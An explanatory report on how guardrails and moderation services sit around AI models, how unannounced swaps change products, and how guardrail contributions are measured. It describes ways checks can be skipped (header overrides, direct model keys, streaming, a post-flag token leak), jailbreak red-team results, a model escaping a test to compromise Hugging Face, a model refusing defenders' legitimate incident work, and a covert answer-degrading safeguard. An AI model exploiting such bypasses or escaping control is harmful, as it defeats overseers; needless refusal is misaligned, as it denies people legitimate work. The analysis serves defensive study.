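# Guardrail and moderation services in AI products: part of the product or external service, and what happens when they are changed unannounced

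## What stands between the user and the model

AI products such as chatbots, coding assistants and customer-service agents rarely connect users directly to a language model. They usually place other software in between, some of it meant to limit harm. A guardrail is a check outside the model's ordinary answer generation that can flag, block, rewrite or redirect a prompt or an answer. It is separate from the model's trained tendency to refuse some requests. Many guardrails rely on a moderation API, a network service that scores text or images for categories of harm, such as violence or self-harm. The software that calls the API determines what happens next.

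Guardrails usually involve at least two parties. The provider supplies the model or the guardrail, and the deployer builds and runs the product that uses it. Some deployers specify, test and release a guardrail together with the rest of the product, while others call a guardrail that another party runs and updates. These arrangements have no standard names, so this report uses "constituent service" as a working term for the first and "external service" for the second. *Introducing the Generative Application Firewall (GAF)* (2026) notes that the field's terms often overlap, and separates "guardrails" (constraints on what a model may do) from a "prompt guard" (a model that inspects prompts before they reach the main one).

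### One prompt, step by step

Suppose a software company runs a support chatbot, and a customer types, "I'm ana@example.com. How do I kill a child process that keeps restarting?" The question is harmless, since a child process is a program that another program has started. But the message contains an email address, and a classifier could flag the words "kill a child". The request path is the sequence of software that this prompt and its answer pass through.

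The customer's text first reaches the deployer's application, which adds the company's standing instructions for the model and the earlier turns of the conversation. The deployer decides what goes into this input. A check at this point can use information that is harder to get later. SCC DigitalHub's *AI Service Guardrails*, part of the documentation for an AI platform, gives user identity and session history as examples.

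The gateway comes next. It is a proxy that sits between applications and models and applies shared rules. According to *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026), the gateway picks the provider, model service and network address for each request, and determines which failures justify trying another route. The application's encrypted connection usually ends at the gateway, which exposes prompts, credentials and answers to the gateway's operator, who also writes the rules.

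The gateway may then run an input check. TrueFoundry, which sells such a gateway, describes two kinds of guardrail in its *AI Gateway Guardrails Overview*. A "mutate" guardrail rewrites the prompt, here replacing Ana's email address with a placeholder, and the model call waits until it finishes. A "validate" guardrail passes or fails the prompt without changing it. TrueFoundry runs input validation at the same time as the model call to save the user a wait, so the model may start processing a prompt that the guardrail then rejects. If the check fails, the gateway cancels the call.

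Other checks return scores without deciding what happens to the content. OpenAI's moderation endpoint accepts text and images and covers 13 categories of harm. It returns a score between 0 and 1 and a true-or-false value for each category, plus one overall flag. OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, so the deployer chooses whether a flagged prompt leads to a refusal, a human review or only a log entry.

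The prompt now reaches the model provider's endpoint, the address at which the provider serves the model. The provider may run its own checks there. OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk, can hold back a streamed answer while it runs further checks, and can cut off a user or a whole organisation after repeated violations. OpenAI makes these decisions, and the deployer learns of them from an error or a warning email. If no check intervenes, the endpoint returns the model's text, which may itself be a refusal.

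An output check examines the model's answer and also returns a score, a verdict or a rewritten version. TrueFoundry's sequence first rewrites the answer, for example to remove a leaked password, and then passes or fails it. By then the deployer has to pay for the answer even if nobody sees it.

Streaming upsets this order because the answer goes out in pieces as the model produces it. TrueFoundry doesn't apply output guardrails to streamed answers. OpenAI can return moderation scores with a generated answer, but if the answer is streamed, the scores arrive only once the whole output exists. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes the filter for OpenAI models on its Azure cloud. Finished segments go to the user until the filter detects prohibited content. The stream then stops, but the user may already have read the beginning.

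Finally, the application receives an answer or a notice that there isn't one, and the deployer's code determines what Ana sees. On Azure, a blocked prompt returns an HTTP 400 error, and a blocked answer has the finish reason `content_filter`. Microsoft tells developers to check for that value because the accompanying text may be incomplete.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

Somebody has to choose a threshold, the score at or above which the guardrail flags an item. In an invented example, a violence classifier scores ten prompts. Eight are harmless and score 0.02, 0.04, 0.07, 0.10, 0.15, 0.28, 0.46 and 0.62, the last of which is Ana's question about the child process. Two are harmful and score 0.55 and 0.91.

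With a threshold of 0.50, the guardrail flags both harmful prompts and Ana's, which is a false positive. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that the guardrail flags, in this case 1 in 8, or 12.5%. Raising the threshold to 0.70 removes the false positive but lets through the harmful prompt that scored 0.55. That is a false negative, and it means the guardrail misses half of the harmful prompts. Lowering the threshold to 0.40 catches both harmful prompts but flags 2 of the 8 harmless ones. No threshold gets all ten prompts right, because one harmless prompt scored higher than one harmful prompt, so the choice of threshold determines which kind of error is more common.

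Some services grade text in steps instead of giving it a continuous score. Microsoft's filter rates text as safe, low, medium or high in each of four categories (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm), with a default threshold of medium for all four. Filtering outputs can cause another kind of false positive. OpenAI warns that a model's refusal can be flagged merely because it discusses the harmful thing the model declines to help with.

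### Four places for a check

A guardrail is hardest to see when it runs inside the model provider's endpoint, as Microsoft's filter and OpenAI's GPT-5 checks do. A provider can also run different checks in different products. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* states that the safeguards in its API differ from those in Codex, its coding product. *Trust The Typical* (2026) describes a guardrail placed even deeper, called T3, which runs inside vLLM, a program that schedules and runs model requests. There it can stop a flagged answer while the model is still generating it.

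A check in the deployer's own code is simpler because it needs no extra infrastructure, only a function that runs before each model call and another that runs after it. But SCC DigitalHub points out that every application has to implement the same logic correctly, and that anyone who calls the model directly skips the check. A gateway removes the duplication by applying one set of rules to many applications, and an administrator can change those rules without redeploying any of them. However, it adds a network hop and can become a bottleneck.

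Finally, the check can run at a separate vendor. The application or the gateway sends the vendor the text and gets back a score or verdict. TrueFoundry lists around twenty such integrations, including OpenAI's moderation endpoint and Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety. The deployer gets a ready-made classifier but has to send the text to another company.

Product labels are a poor guide to whether a deployer has bought a built-in guardrail or an external service. TrueFoundry describes its content-moderation guardrail as built in, and it needs no outside account, but it runs on OpenAI's moderation API. Its built-in check for prompt injection (text written to hijack the model's instructions) runs on a Microsoft service. Microsoft sells one family of classifiers in two ways. In *What is the architectural relationship between Azure AI Content Safety and Azure AI Foundry Guardrails*, a customer,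 Jonathan (2026), asked whether the two were the same. A Microsoft moderator replied that developers call Content Safety from their own code, while Foundry Guardrails applies the same detection models automatically to traffic.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares four large vendors and finds that each uses a different design. Amazon sells a configurable layer. Anthropic enforces its policy on its own servers and gives callers a stop reason. OpenAI offers a separate endpoint, and Google lets callers set a threshold for each category of harm.

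### Three questions that separate constituent from external

A check's position and label say little about whether it is part of the product or an external service. It is more useful to ask whether the check was in the configuration that somebody safety-tested, whether a request can reach the model without it, and who can change it and who decides when.

A constituent service is a guardrail that the deployer specified, tested and released as part of the product, and that all ordinary requests pass through. It changes when the product changes. An external service is one that the product calls and could replace, and it has its own operator and release schedule. Most real services have some features of both.

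| Service | In the tested configuration? | Can a request avoid it? | Who changes it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's built-in filter | Yes, if the deployer tested on Azure with the filter on | Not in ordinary use | The customer sets thresholds; Microsoft runs the classifiers |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | Only if the tests included the call | Yes, if the code omits the call | The deployer sets the policy; OpenAI upgrades the model |
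| Gateway that calls an outside guardrail | Only if the tests went through the gateway with the same rules | Not if the gateway is the only route | The gateway's administrators and the guardrail's vendor |

Microsoft's filter looks the most like part of the product. It is on by default, and according to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, any customer may change its thresholds but needs approval to turn it partly or fully off. A customer's administrators can also require minimum guardrail controls for every model deployment in a subscription. However, a developer can override a deployment's filter configuration for a single request by adding a header that names a different one. A request also completes without filtering if the filter is down.

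Whether a guardrail has been tested depends on whose tests one means. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), a survey of what providers disclose about changes after release, notes that OpenAI's own API does not have Azure's default filter, so the same underlying model behaves differently on the two services. A deployer who tested a product through OpenAI and then moved it to Azure would be running a guardrail they had never tested. The filter is external to the deployer, because Microsoft operates the classifiers.

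The second answer is the opposite for OpenAI's moderation endpoint, because requests don't have to go through it. Even when a developer asks for moderation scores in the same request, the model generates its response as usual and the scores are returned alongside it. The deployer may still have tested the product with the moderation call in place, which would make the check part of the tested configuration. OpenAI maintains the endpoint, and says it plans to keep upgrading the underlying model and that policies built on the scores may need recalibration. Ordinary requests can't opt out of OpenAI's compulsory checks on GPT-5, but OpenAI reserves the right to change the enforcement criteria there too.

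The integration-software company MuleSoft offers an example of the third kind, a gateway policy that sends prompts and answers to Azure AI Content Safety in two independent phases. The policy covers every request if the gateway is the only route to the model, but an application with its own key to the model provider can bypass it. Individual requests can also change which checks run. TrueFoundry lets a developer add guardrails to a request through a header, but the gateway's own policies still run, whereas Microsoft's header replaces one configuration with another.

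Gateways complicate testing because a platform team can attach a guardrail to a product's traffic, or detach it, long after the product team has finished its tests, without changing the product's code. At least two parties can then alter the result: the administrators who write the gateway's rules and the vendor that trains the classifier.

A guardrail can be unavoidable and still change on someone else's schedule, like Microsoft's filter, or be thoroughly tested and still easy to skip, like a moderation call. Where the answers conflict, the question of who can change the guardrail matters most for unannounced change, because if every request must pass a check that another company can alter overnight, one alteration reaches every user of the product.

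Outsiders have trouble finding out what stands between the user and the model. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine model providers and found that none gives the public a way to confirm that the classifier set-up in use matches the one in the published safety evaluation.

### Silent swaps and silent updates

A silent swap means replacing, re-pointing, disabling or moving a guardrail without telling those who rely on it. These four forms look quite different in practice.

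- Replacement puts one guardrail in the place of another. Microsoft warns that a guardrail assigned to an agent (a model that can also use tools) fully overrides the guardrail on the underlying model. A colleague who assigns one can thereby remove checks that the rest of the team still assumes are running.
- Re-pointing keeps the name and changes what it leads to. OpenAI's `omni-moderation-latest` is an alias, a name whose target can change, as opposed to a snapshot, which names one fixed version. A gateway operator can also re-point a guardrail by changing the address behind a rule.
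- Disabling can happen by accident. A developer on TrueFoundry's gateway who turns on streaming to make a chatbot feel faster also turns off its output guardrails, without opening the guardrail settings.
- Moving keeps the classifier and changes its position. A deployer might shift a check from its own code to the gateway, or from before the model call to alongside it. The scores stay the same, but the requests that the check covers, or what the model has received by the time a verdict arrives, may not.

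A change can be unannounced to some people and known to others. A deployer that switches vendors knows about the switch, but its users may not. When a vendor retrains its classifier, the deployer may not know either.

Abraham and Bucknall use a related term, "silent update", for a change to a deployed AI system that materially affects what users experience, without corresponding public disclosure. For scoring, they check whether the disclosure ties the change to a named version and an effective date. They sort changes into three layers: the model layer (such as new weights), the system layer (classifiers, standing instructions, routing) and the surface layer (differences between a company's chatbot and its API). The definition covers all three, and they state that an undisclosed change to a safety classifier counts even if the model's weights don't change. This matters because, in their reading,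 current governance frameworks focus mainly on the model layer.

Silent updates and silent swaps overlap, but a silent update can involve any part of the system, while a silent swap involves only the guardrail. A vendor that emails its customers about a new classifier but publishes nothing has still made a silent update if behaviour changes materially. If a deployer secretly replaces one guardrail with another that gives nearly identical verdicts, that is a silent swap but probably not a silent update, since users would see no material difference.

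It can be hard to tell from the outside whether either has happened. In January 2026 a developer at LG Electronics posted *Content Filter Severity Downgrade* (2026) on Microsoft's support forum. Azure's filter had blocked some prompts as high-severity violence, including a request to check the news about Yemen. The same prompts were now passing with a low rating, and the developer reported no change to LG's settings. The new ratings look more sensible, so this may have been an improvement. The developer asked whether Microsoft had changed the classifier. Microsoft's published summary doesn't answer that question. It records that staff shared filter settings that blocked the prompts and that the customer accepted the case as resolved.

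## Two views: part of the product, or a separate service

Suppose Microsoft did retrain the classifier that checks LG's prompts. LG's code stayed the same, but its users could now get answers that the filter used to block. On the product view, LG's product changed, because the guardrail is part of what people use. On the separation view, LG has a product that calls a service run by Microsoft, and it is better if the two can change independently.

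Model developers give the fullest statements of the product view when they explain why they released a model. The fullest statements of the separation view come mostly from companies that sell guardrails, gateways or security. Both groups have a commercial interest in the view they support.

### The case for making it part of the product

In September 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on its pre-release tests, describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations with identical weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that block some work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos relaxes some of those safeguards for vetted people and organisations. The two products therefore differ mainly in their guardrails, and Anthropic states in each section of the card which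 of the two it tested.

Anthropic's risk assessment also depends on guardrails. As a precaution, Anthropic treats the model as able to give significant help to someone with basic technical training who wants to make a known chemical or biological weapon. It still judges the catastrophic risk "low, but still not negligible", citing protections that include real-time classifiers, controls on who is exempt from them, a bug bounty and rapid responses to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a safeguard). Without the classifiers, Anthropic would need a new justification for that judgement.

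OpenAI had reasoned in much the same way in February in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), which covers the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity under its policy for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. These included safety training, account enforcement and a two-stage monitor, in which a fast classifier picks out conversations about cybersecurity and a reasoning model then decides whether the content is safe to show. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about a stronger model, again based on refusals, classifiers and monitoring together.

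The main argument for the product view follows from these documents:

1. A developer's safety claim is about a model and its safeguards together.
2. A different guardrail can change which harmful requests succeed, even if the weights stay the same.
3. Nobody knows how large that change is without new tests.
4. Therefore, after a swap, the old test results no longer support the claim, and what users have is in effect a different product.

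Abraham and Bucknall, who count classifiers as part of the deployed system, reach a similar conclusion from outside the companies. Regulators and deployers use published evaluations as evidence of how a system behaves, and that evidence is useful only if someone can connect the evaluated system to the one in service. Abraham and Bucknall would therefore require providers to disclose changes to classifiers.

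The best reply comes from OpenAI's own system card. Red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, spent 3,526 hours on the Codex reasoning monitor, but they attacked it with earlier models, from GPT-5.2-thinking in December 2025 to GPT-5.2-Codex in January 2026. During testing, OpenAI updated the monitor's configuration a few times and revised the policy that defines what to block. It acknowledged that a newer model could change some results, "but likely not significantly", and went ahead.

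Changes to a guardrail or a model weaken old evidence to different degrees, and some leave it mostly intact, so the conclusion in step 4 is too strong. If every change made the old results worthless, OpenAI's evidence would not have covered its own product on launch day. But OpenAI knew what had changed in both the model and the monitor when it judged that its evidence still applied. A deployer whose vendor replaces a classifier without notice doesn't know what changed, so the argument still applies to unannounced changes.

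Another argument for making safeguards part of the product is that an outside vendor receiving only prompts and answers over a network can't read the model's internal activations (the values it computes while processing text) or its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works). Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguard starts with a probe that reads activations on all traffic and escalates what it flags to a separate classifier model, which helps decide whether to block the conversation. OpenAI added activation classifiers with GPT-5.6 and monitors Astra's chain of thought.

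The right level of strictness also depends on the model. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model is better at cyberattacks, and accepted that its classifiers would block some harmless requests. If the strongest checks need access to the model's internals, and how strict they should be depends on what it can do, then the company that builds the model is best placed to build the guardrail.

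This argument is good for a small number of severe harms but much weaker for ordinary ones. A shop that wants to keep customers' email addresses out of prompts doesn't need access to the model's activations, and a bank's rule against giving tax advice has nothing to do with how good the model is at hacking. Access also depends on who runs the model. A company that hosts an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, can attach its own probe.

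A third argument for the product view is that a company that controls both the model and the guardrail is in the best position to notice when the guardrail no longer matches its published description, because it learns of every change to either. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic changed one of the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1, and then revised the system card. It rewrote the description of the safeguard, removed a footnote on how models had behaved under the old version, and noted that some concerns about the model's welfare applied only to that version.

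However, the same episode is also the best evidence against leaving everything to one company. According to thezvi's blog post *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the original safeguard was supposed to make Fable's help less effective on a narrow set of requests about developing frontier AI models, without telling the user, for instance by modifying the prompt or steering the model internally. Anthropic reversed this within 48 hours, after a hostile reaction, and flagged users are now visibly switched to a weaker model. An outside service that only reads text and returns a score could not have interfered with the model in this way. Critics were able to object because Anthropic had announced the safeguard in the system card. Otherwise, users would have had to work out for themselves why some answers were worse than others.

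### The case for keeping it separate

*OneShield* (DeLuca, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a guardrail system that IBM built to work with any model. The paper argues that existing guardrails are hard to adapt to a company's needs, and that their behaviour can be inconsistent and difficult to interpret. It adds that many are built into the model, so they risk being self-referential and having blind spots. OneShield instead runs a set of small detectors in parallel, independently of the model, and passes all their findings to a policy manager that decides what to do.

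The most practical argument for a separate guardrail service is portability. A company that uses models from several providers wants the same rule to apply to all of them, such as a rule that no customer's bank details may leave the company. Each provider's built-in guardrail covers only that provider's service and differs from the others, so the company should enforce its rule in a separate service.

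*From Regex to GPU* (2026), published by the gateway vendor Traefik, applies this to outages. If an overloaded provider returns an error, the gateway can resend the request to another provider's model, and the guardrails of the company using the gateway still apply. If that company had relied on the first provider's guardrail, its rules would have changed during the outage.

IBM uses OneShield's detectors on live conversations with models, on training data, and on public contributions to InstructLab, an open-source project for improving language models. On InstructLab, a bot checked more than 1,200 submissions, and human reviewers confirmed potential violations in 8.25% of them.

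But a portable guardrail still needs a new test in each place where it runs, because its performance can change. On its original test data, OneShield's self-harm detector had a precision of 96%, meaning that 96% of the items it flagged were about self-harm. On the InstructLab data, its precision was between 30% and 38%, depending on which part of a submission it was reading. Yet it missed no real cases there, and it flagged well under 1% of the harmless items, compared with 2% in the original test. Precision probably fell because hardly anyone contributing to InstructLab writes about self-harm, so a few false alarms outnumbered the real cases. The original test would therefore have been a poor basis for planning the reviewers' workload.

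Then there is separation of duties, the principle behind outside auditors. Applied to guardrails, it goes roughly like this:

1. A model provider has a stake in the verdicts on its own model, since both a harmful answer and an irritating refusal can cost it customers.
2. A guardrail built by the same people, perhaps from the same data, may make the same mistakes as the model.
3. A guardrail from somebody else avoids both problems.
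4. Therefore, the party being checked shouldn't run the check.

Step 3 is the weak one, because a different owner doesn't guarantee different mistakes. FutureAGI, which makes a guardrail called Protect, is independent of the large model developers. But Avinash, Pareek and Hada (2025) explain in *Protect* that they built it on Gemma-3n, a Google model, and used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to correct the labels in its training data. A deployer who used Protect to check Gemini would be relying on an outside company's guardrail whose judgements were partly learned from Gemini. The vendor also has an interest in not blocking too much, because its customers can leave if it does.

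A provider can build some separation into its own system, as Anthropic does when a second model judges the conversation. That might reduce shared mistakes, but the provider still has a conflict of interest. Outside ownership helps with that conflict and different training helps with blind spots, so a deployer who wants both has to ask who owns the guardrail and how its model was trained.

The argument from control is more heated. In *The safety penalty*, Bianco (2026) speaks for the teams that defend organisations against attacks. He writes for Talos, the threat-intelligence group of the network company Cisco. His example is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test and compromised the company's systems. Hugging Face's usual cloud model refused to help investigate, so staff had to switch to an open-weight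 model, GLM-5.2, which delayed the response.

Bianco argues that providers design their guardrails for the general public, while defenders need help with malware and working exploits, requests that look harmful out of context. Attackers pick a model that doesn't refuse, so refusals delay only the defenders. He concludes that the organisation using the AI should have the final say over what it may do, which he calls "operational sovereignty". He wants security teams to track how often their models refuse, and to either keep a fallback ready or use a model that won't refuse.

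OpenAI's figures partly support the complaint about overblocking. On a deliberately difficult set of test prompts, only 37.1% of the user prompts that the Codex monitor flagged were harmful or high-risk. OpenAI says it accepted low precision to catch more of the dangerous exchanges. That choice is defensible for a product with a huge public audience, but a hospital's security team would probably choose differently during an attack.

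Yet a separate guardrail wouldn't have helped Hugging Face, because a deployer's own guardrail can add refusals to the provider's but can't remove any. If the hosted model or the provider's classifier refuses to look at malware, replacing the check at the gateway won't help. Bianco is really arguing for a choice of models, and he doesn't distinguish a model's trained refusals from the guardrails around it. Providers have also begun to loosen their guardrails for customers they trust. OpenAI lets verified defenders keep access to advanced cyber capabilities, and Anthropic plans something similar for Mythos 5.1. Customers also have some control over built-in checks. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, a customer can set Fable 5 either to refuse a flagged prompt or to pass it to a weaker model. In all these cases, the provider still decides what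 to flag and whom to trust.

The last argument for separation is speed, because laws and threats change more often than most companies want to release a product. Partly for this reason, DeLuca and colleagues separate detecting a risk from acting on it. A detector reports that a passage contains a person's name, and a policy for the relevant jurisdiction determines whether to mask it. A policy can also combine findings. It might allow names and mildly offensive language but block a sentence that contains both a name and any trace of hate. An administrator can change this rule without retraining a detector or releasing the product again.

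Anyone who can change the rules without a release can also change the product's behaviour without the tests that normally come with one. Replacing the checker is riskier still, because checkers differ in what they classify as harmful. When Avinash and colleagues had Gemini review the labels on about 48,000 pieces of text, its labels differed from the originals on 20.9% of them. It changed 9,738 items from fail to pass and only 341 from pass to fail. Many of the original labels had come from keyword matching, so the new ones may well be better. But a guardrail trained on the old labels would probably block quite different things from one trained on the new labels.

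### Separate from what?

OneShield fits both views, because it is separate from the models it checks but also part of a product. Its makers insist that it is independent of any model, and they also describe it as "an integral part" of IBM's internal platform for data and models, where new code has to pass reviews and tests before it goes into service.

This suggests that the two views conflict less than they seem to. Portability, separation of duties and freedom of choice are reasons to separate the guardrail from the model provider. The argument about test results is a reason to include the guardrail in whatever the deployer tests and releases. A deployer can do both by choosing an independent guardrail, fixing its version, and testing and releasing it with the product. The views do conflict over the ability to change the rules at any time, which the deployer gives up under this approach.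 They also conflict over the few severe harms for which the best guardrail needs access to the model's internals, because only the provider of a hosted model can supply that access.

### Using both

Many deployers have a layered design, whether or not they planned one. If they call a hosted model through a gateway with its own guardrails, the provider's checks also run.

Traefik recommends layering guardrails that check for different things. Its gateway can combine fixed text patterns, Microsoft's Presidio software for finding personal data, three NVIDIA safety classifiers and IBM's Granite Guardian model. A pattern can find a credit-card number in under a millisecond, while Granite Guardian can check whether an answer agrees with the documents the model was given.

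Adding layers increases delay and cost. Avinash and colleagues, who promote their own guardrail, warn that chaining several checks causes delays and reliability problems. Traefik puts the minimum delay for the three NVIDIA classifiers at 180 to 350 milliseconds if they run one after another. If they run in parallel, the user waits only for the slowest, which takes at least about 200 milliseconds. Either way, each classifier needs its own graphics processor with at least 24 GB of memory.

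The safety benefit depends on whether the layers make different mistakes. Suppose three guardrails each miss 20% of harmful prompts and flag 2% of harmless ones (invented figures), and any of them can block a request. If their errors are independent, a harmful prompt has a 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, chance of getting past all three. But the chance that at least one flags a harmless prompt is 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9%, nearly three times the rate for a single guardrail. If all three make exactly the same mistakes, they still miss 20%, and the deployer is paying for two guardrails that add nothing. Real guardrails fall somewhere in between, and where they fall depends largely on their training data and base models.

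Layering also leaves a gap in testing. Anthropic tests Fable 5.1 with its own classifiers, and a guardrail vendor tests its own product, but neither has tested the combination that a particular deployer runs. The layers can also interfere with each other. If a gateway masks part of a prompt to protect someone's privacy, it might hide the detail that would have led the provider's classifier to flag the request.

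It can also become hard to tell which layer blocked a request. When a guard blocks a request, Traefik's gateway normally returns an error. Operators can replace the error with an ordinary success code and a refusal message, because an error may crash an AI agent in the middle of a long task. A tool that counts errors will then miss these blocks, and a user may not know whether the refusal came from the model, the provider's guardrail or the gateway. If one layer stops working, the others may catch enough that nobody notices until a request arrives that only the failed layer would have stopped.

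### The facts in dispute

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how much delay a defender should tolerate to keep a tool away from attackers. Much of it depends on facts that could turn out either way:

- How much of a product's safety behaviour comes from its guardrails? The more they contribute, the closer a swap comes to creating a new product. The answer may differ by type of harm. Anthropic cites classifiers among its main protections against weapons-related misuse, whereas OpenAI calls the model's own alignment the "primary lever" against misaligned behaviour and treats monitoring as an additional layer.
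- How often do guardrails change without notice, and how much do their decisions change? If vendors announced every update and kept old versions available, a deployer could use an external service and still know what it had tested.
- What happens when a guardrail fails? A separate service adds another thing that can break, but the harm depends on whether requests then stop or go through unchecked.
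- Who can actually change the guardrail, switch it off or read what passes through it? A contract may give the deployer control that it doesn't have in practice.
- Can the deployer, or anyone else, detect a change? A replaceable guardrail is much less worrying if someone would notice the replacement within an hour.
- Who has to answer for the result? A company that is responsible for the whole product has good reason to refuse a guardrail that another company can change at will.

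## How much of a product's safety behaviour comes from its guardrails

Anyone who can switch a guardrail off can measure what it contributes. The tester runs the same set of harmful and harmless prompts with the guardrail off and then on, keeping the model's version and standing instructions the same. Each run gives the share of harmful prompts that lead to a harmful answer and the share of harmless prompts that are refused. The guardrail's contribution is the difference between the runs, which includes both the reduction in harmful answers and the increase in refusals of harmless requests. Testers need to report both, because a guardrail that blocked everything would prevent every harmful answer but also refuse every harmless request.

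A tester can measure a product's safety with and without its guardrail in one run if the guardrail works in shadow mode, recording its verdicts without acting on them. The tester grades every answer, then counts how many of the harmful ones the guardrail would have stopped. Using the same answers for both measurements removes some noise, since a model can answer the same prompt differently each time.

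Deployers can compare a product's behaviour with and without a guardrail when the guardrail is a moderation call in their own code, but not when it is one of OpenAI's compulsory checks on GPT-5. On Azure, they would need Microsoft's approval to turn the filter off. For many built-in guardrails, only the provider can run the comparison, and it has an interest in the result.

### The arithmetic of two layers

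Suppose a tester sends a product 1,000 harmful prompts. The model refuses 800 and answers 200, or 20%. The guardrail catches 90% of those 200, so 20 get through, which is 2% of the prompts. The guardrail's contribution is the difference, 18 percentage points. In general, if the model answers a share *a* of harmful prompts and the guardrail catches a share *c* of those, then *a* × (1 − *c*) gets through and the guardrail's contribution is *a* × *c*.

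How much a guardrail contributes therefore depends as much on the model as on the guardrail. The same guardrail would contribute 54 percentage points if the product's model answered 60% of harmful prompts, but 0.9 points if the model answered only 1%.

Models differ a lot in how often they refuse, even within one company's range. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex system card gives refusal rates on one set of questions about creating biological threats, counting answers that leave out risky details as refusals. GPT-5.2-Codex refused 0.1% of the time, GPT-5.3-Codex 8.3% and GPT-5.2-thinking 30%. The questions test knowledge rather than resistance to misuse, so these rates don't give a value for *a*. But a deployer who moved from GPT-5.2-thinking to GPT-5.2-Codex could end up relying more on its guardrail, even if the guardrail hadn't changed.

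It is tempting to go further and say that guardrails supply some percentage of a product's safety. The trouble is that the two layers overlap. Here is the same invented example with each layer present or absent, showing the share of harmful prompts that get a harmful answer:

| | Guardrail off | Guardrail on |
|---|---|---|
| Model never refuses | 100% | 10% |
| Model refuses 80% | 20% | 2% |

The two layers together remove 98 points. If we add the guardrail first, it removes 90 points and the model's refusals remove the other 8. If we add the refusals first, they remove 80 points and the guardrail removes the other 18. Both 92% and 18% are correct figures for the guardrail's share of the total, because the share depends on which layer we add first.

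The second row applies to an unannounced guardrail swap, because the guardrail changes while the model stays the same. Replacing this guardrail with one that catches 60% would raise the share of harmful prompts that get through from 2% to 8%. Users might not notice, because the model would still refuse four out of five harmful prompts. A small test might not reliably show the change either. With 20 harmful prompts, the tester would expect one or two harmful answers after the swap and probably none before.

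### When both layers miss the same prompts

The calculation assumed that the guardrail catches 90% of the harmful prompts that the model answers. A vendor's 90% may instead be the share of all harmful prompts in a test set that the guardrail flags. Using that figure in the formula assumes that the two layers fail independently, meaning that a harmful prompt that gets past the model is no more likely than any other to get past the guardrail.

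If a model refuses 80% of 1,000 harmful prompts and a guardrail flags 90%, the share that gets past both can be anywhere from 0% to 10%, depending on how much their failures overlap. The model answers 200 of the prompts, and the guardrail misses 100. If the failures are independent, 20 of the missed prompts are among the 200 that the model answers, so 2% get through. If all 100 are among them, 10% get through, five times as many, and the guardrail stops only half of what the model lets past. If the model refuses all 100, nothing gets through.

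The figure for real products is probably above 2% when they face deliberate attacks, because a request disguised well enough to fool the model may also fool a classifier.

Shared training data or a shared base model could have a similar effect. An output check tends to have the opposite effect, because an answer can be plainly harmful even when the prompt looked innocent.

If the model refuses 3% of harmless requests and the guardrail flags 2%, users see refusals on 3% to 5% of them, depending on how much the two groups overlap.

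Persistent attackers are a separate problem. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, someone who makes 200 attempts has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

### The best published comparison

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, January 2025) gives the clearest comparison of results with a guardrail on and off. It describes a guardrail that Anthropic built against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers wrote a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what to allow and what to block, and had a language model use it to generate training examples for two classifiers. One reads the prompt. The other scores the answer as the model writes it, and can stop it partway through.

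The comparison used a version of the classifiers aimed at chemical weapons and jailbreak attempts kept out of the training data. The system refused 14% of the attempts without the classifiers and more than 95% with them. The classifiers therefore raised the refusal rate by at least 81 percentage points and stopped at least 94% of the attempts that the model alone would have let through.

The guardrails raised the refusal rate on real Claude.ai traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or 38 more refusals per 10,000 requests, and increased the computing needed to run the system by 23.7%. Some of those 38 requests may have been harmful, so the increase isn't a pure false-positive rate.

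The 81 points are weak evidence of how much the guardrail adds for ordinary harmful requests. The test consisted entirely of jailbreaks, against which the model's own refusals are weakest. The model would presumably refuse more requests by itself if they were made directly, leaving the guardrail less to block. The test also counted refusals, and a jailbreak that avoids a refusal may still produce nothing useful. Finally, one company ran the test on its own guardrail, for one kind of harm, with models that are now several generations old.

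Sharma and colleagues also ran a much larger test with human attackers. They invited 405 people to try to get answers to ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that works on nearly all the questions in a field. After an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attempts, nobody had got answers to all ten that were even half as detailed as an unrestricted model's.

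That is good evidence that the guarded system was hard to break, but it doesn't compare the same model with and without its classifiers. The unrestricted model served only as a reference for grading, and nobody spent 3,000 hours attacking the same model with its classifiers off. The prototype also refused far more than the later version, so its robustness came with a refusal rate that Anthropic might not have accepted in a product.

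One report from that test looked like a complete success until Anthropic found an error in its deployment code. The output classifier had correctly flagged the answer, but the software around it acted too late, so attackers could receive up to 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) after the flag. An on/off test that records only the classifier's verdicts, as shadow mode does, would not detect this error.

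### Newer guardrails, compared with older ones

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report better results for Anthropic's successor system, but they mostly compare guardrails with one another and include no equivalent test with the guardrails off. The older design used separate classifiers for prompts and answers, while the newer "exchange classifier" judges each answer together with its prompt. They set both designs to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, so that neither could look safer by refusing more.

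Attackers found 13 serious weaknesses in the older system over 695,000 queries and 2 in the newer one over 226,000, a little less than half as many per query. The counts are small, so the difference could be luck. At the older system's rate, 226,000 queries would have turned up about four. The newer system also took longer to break. Attackers found four universal jailbreaks in the older system, after an average of 27 hours by their own estimate, and one in the newer system, after 100 hours.

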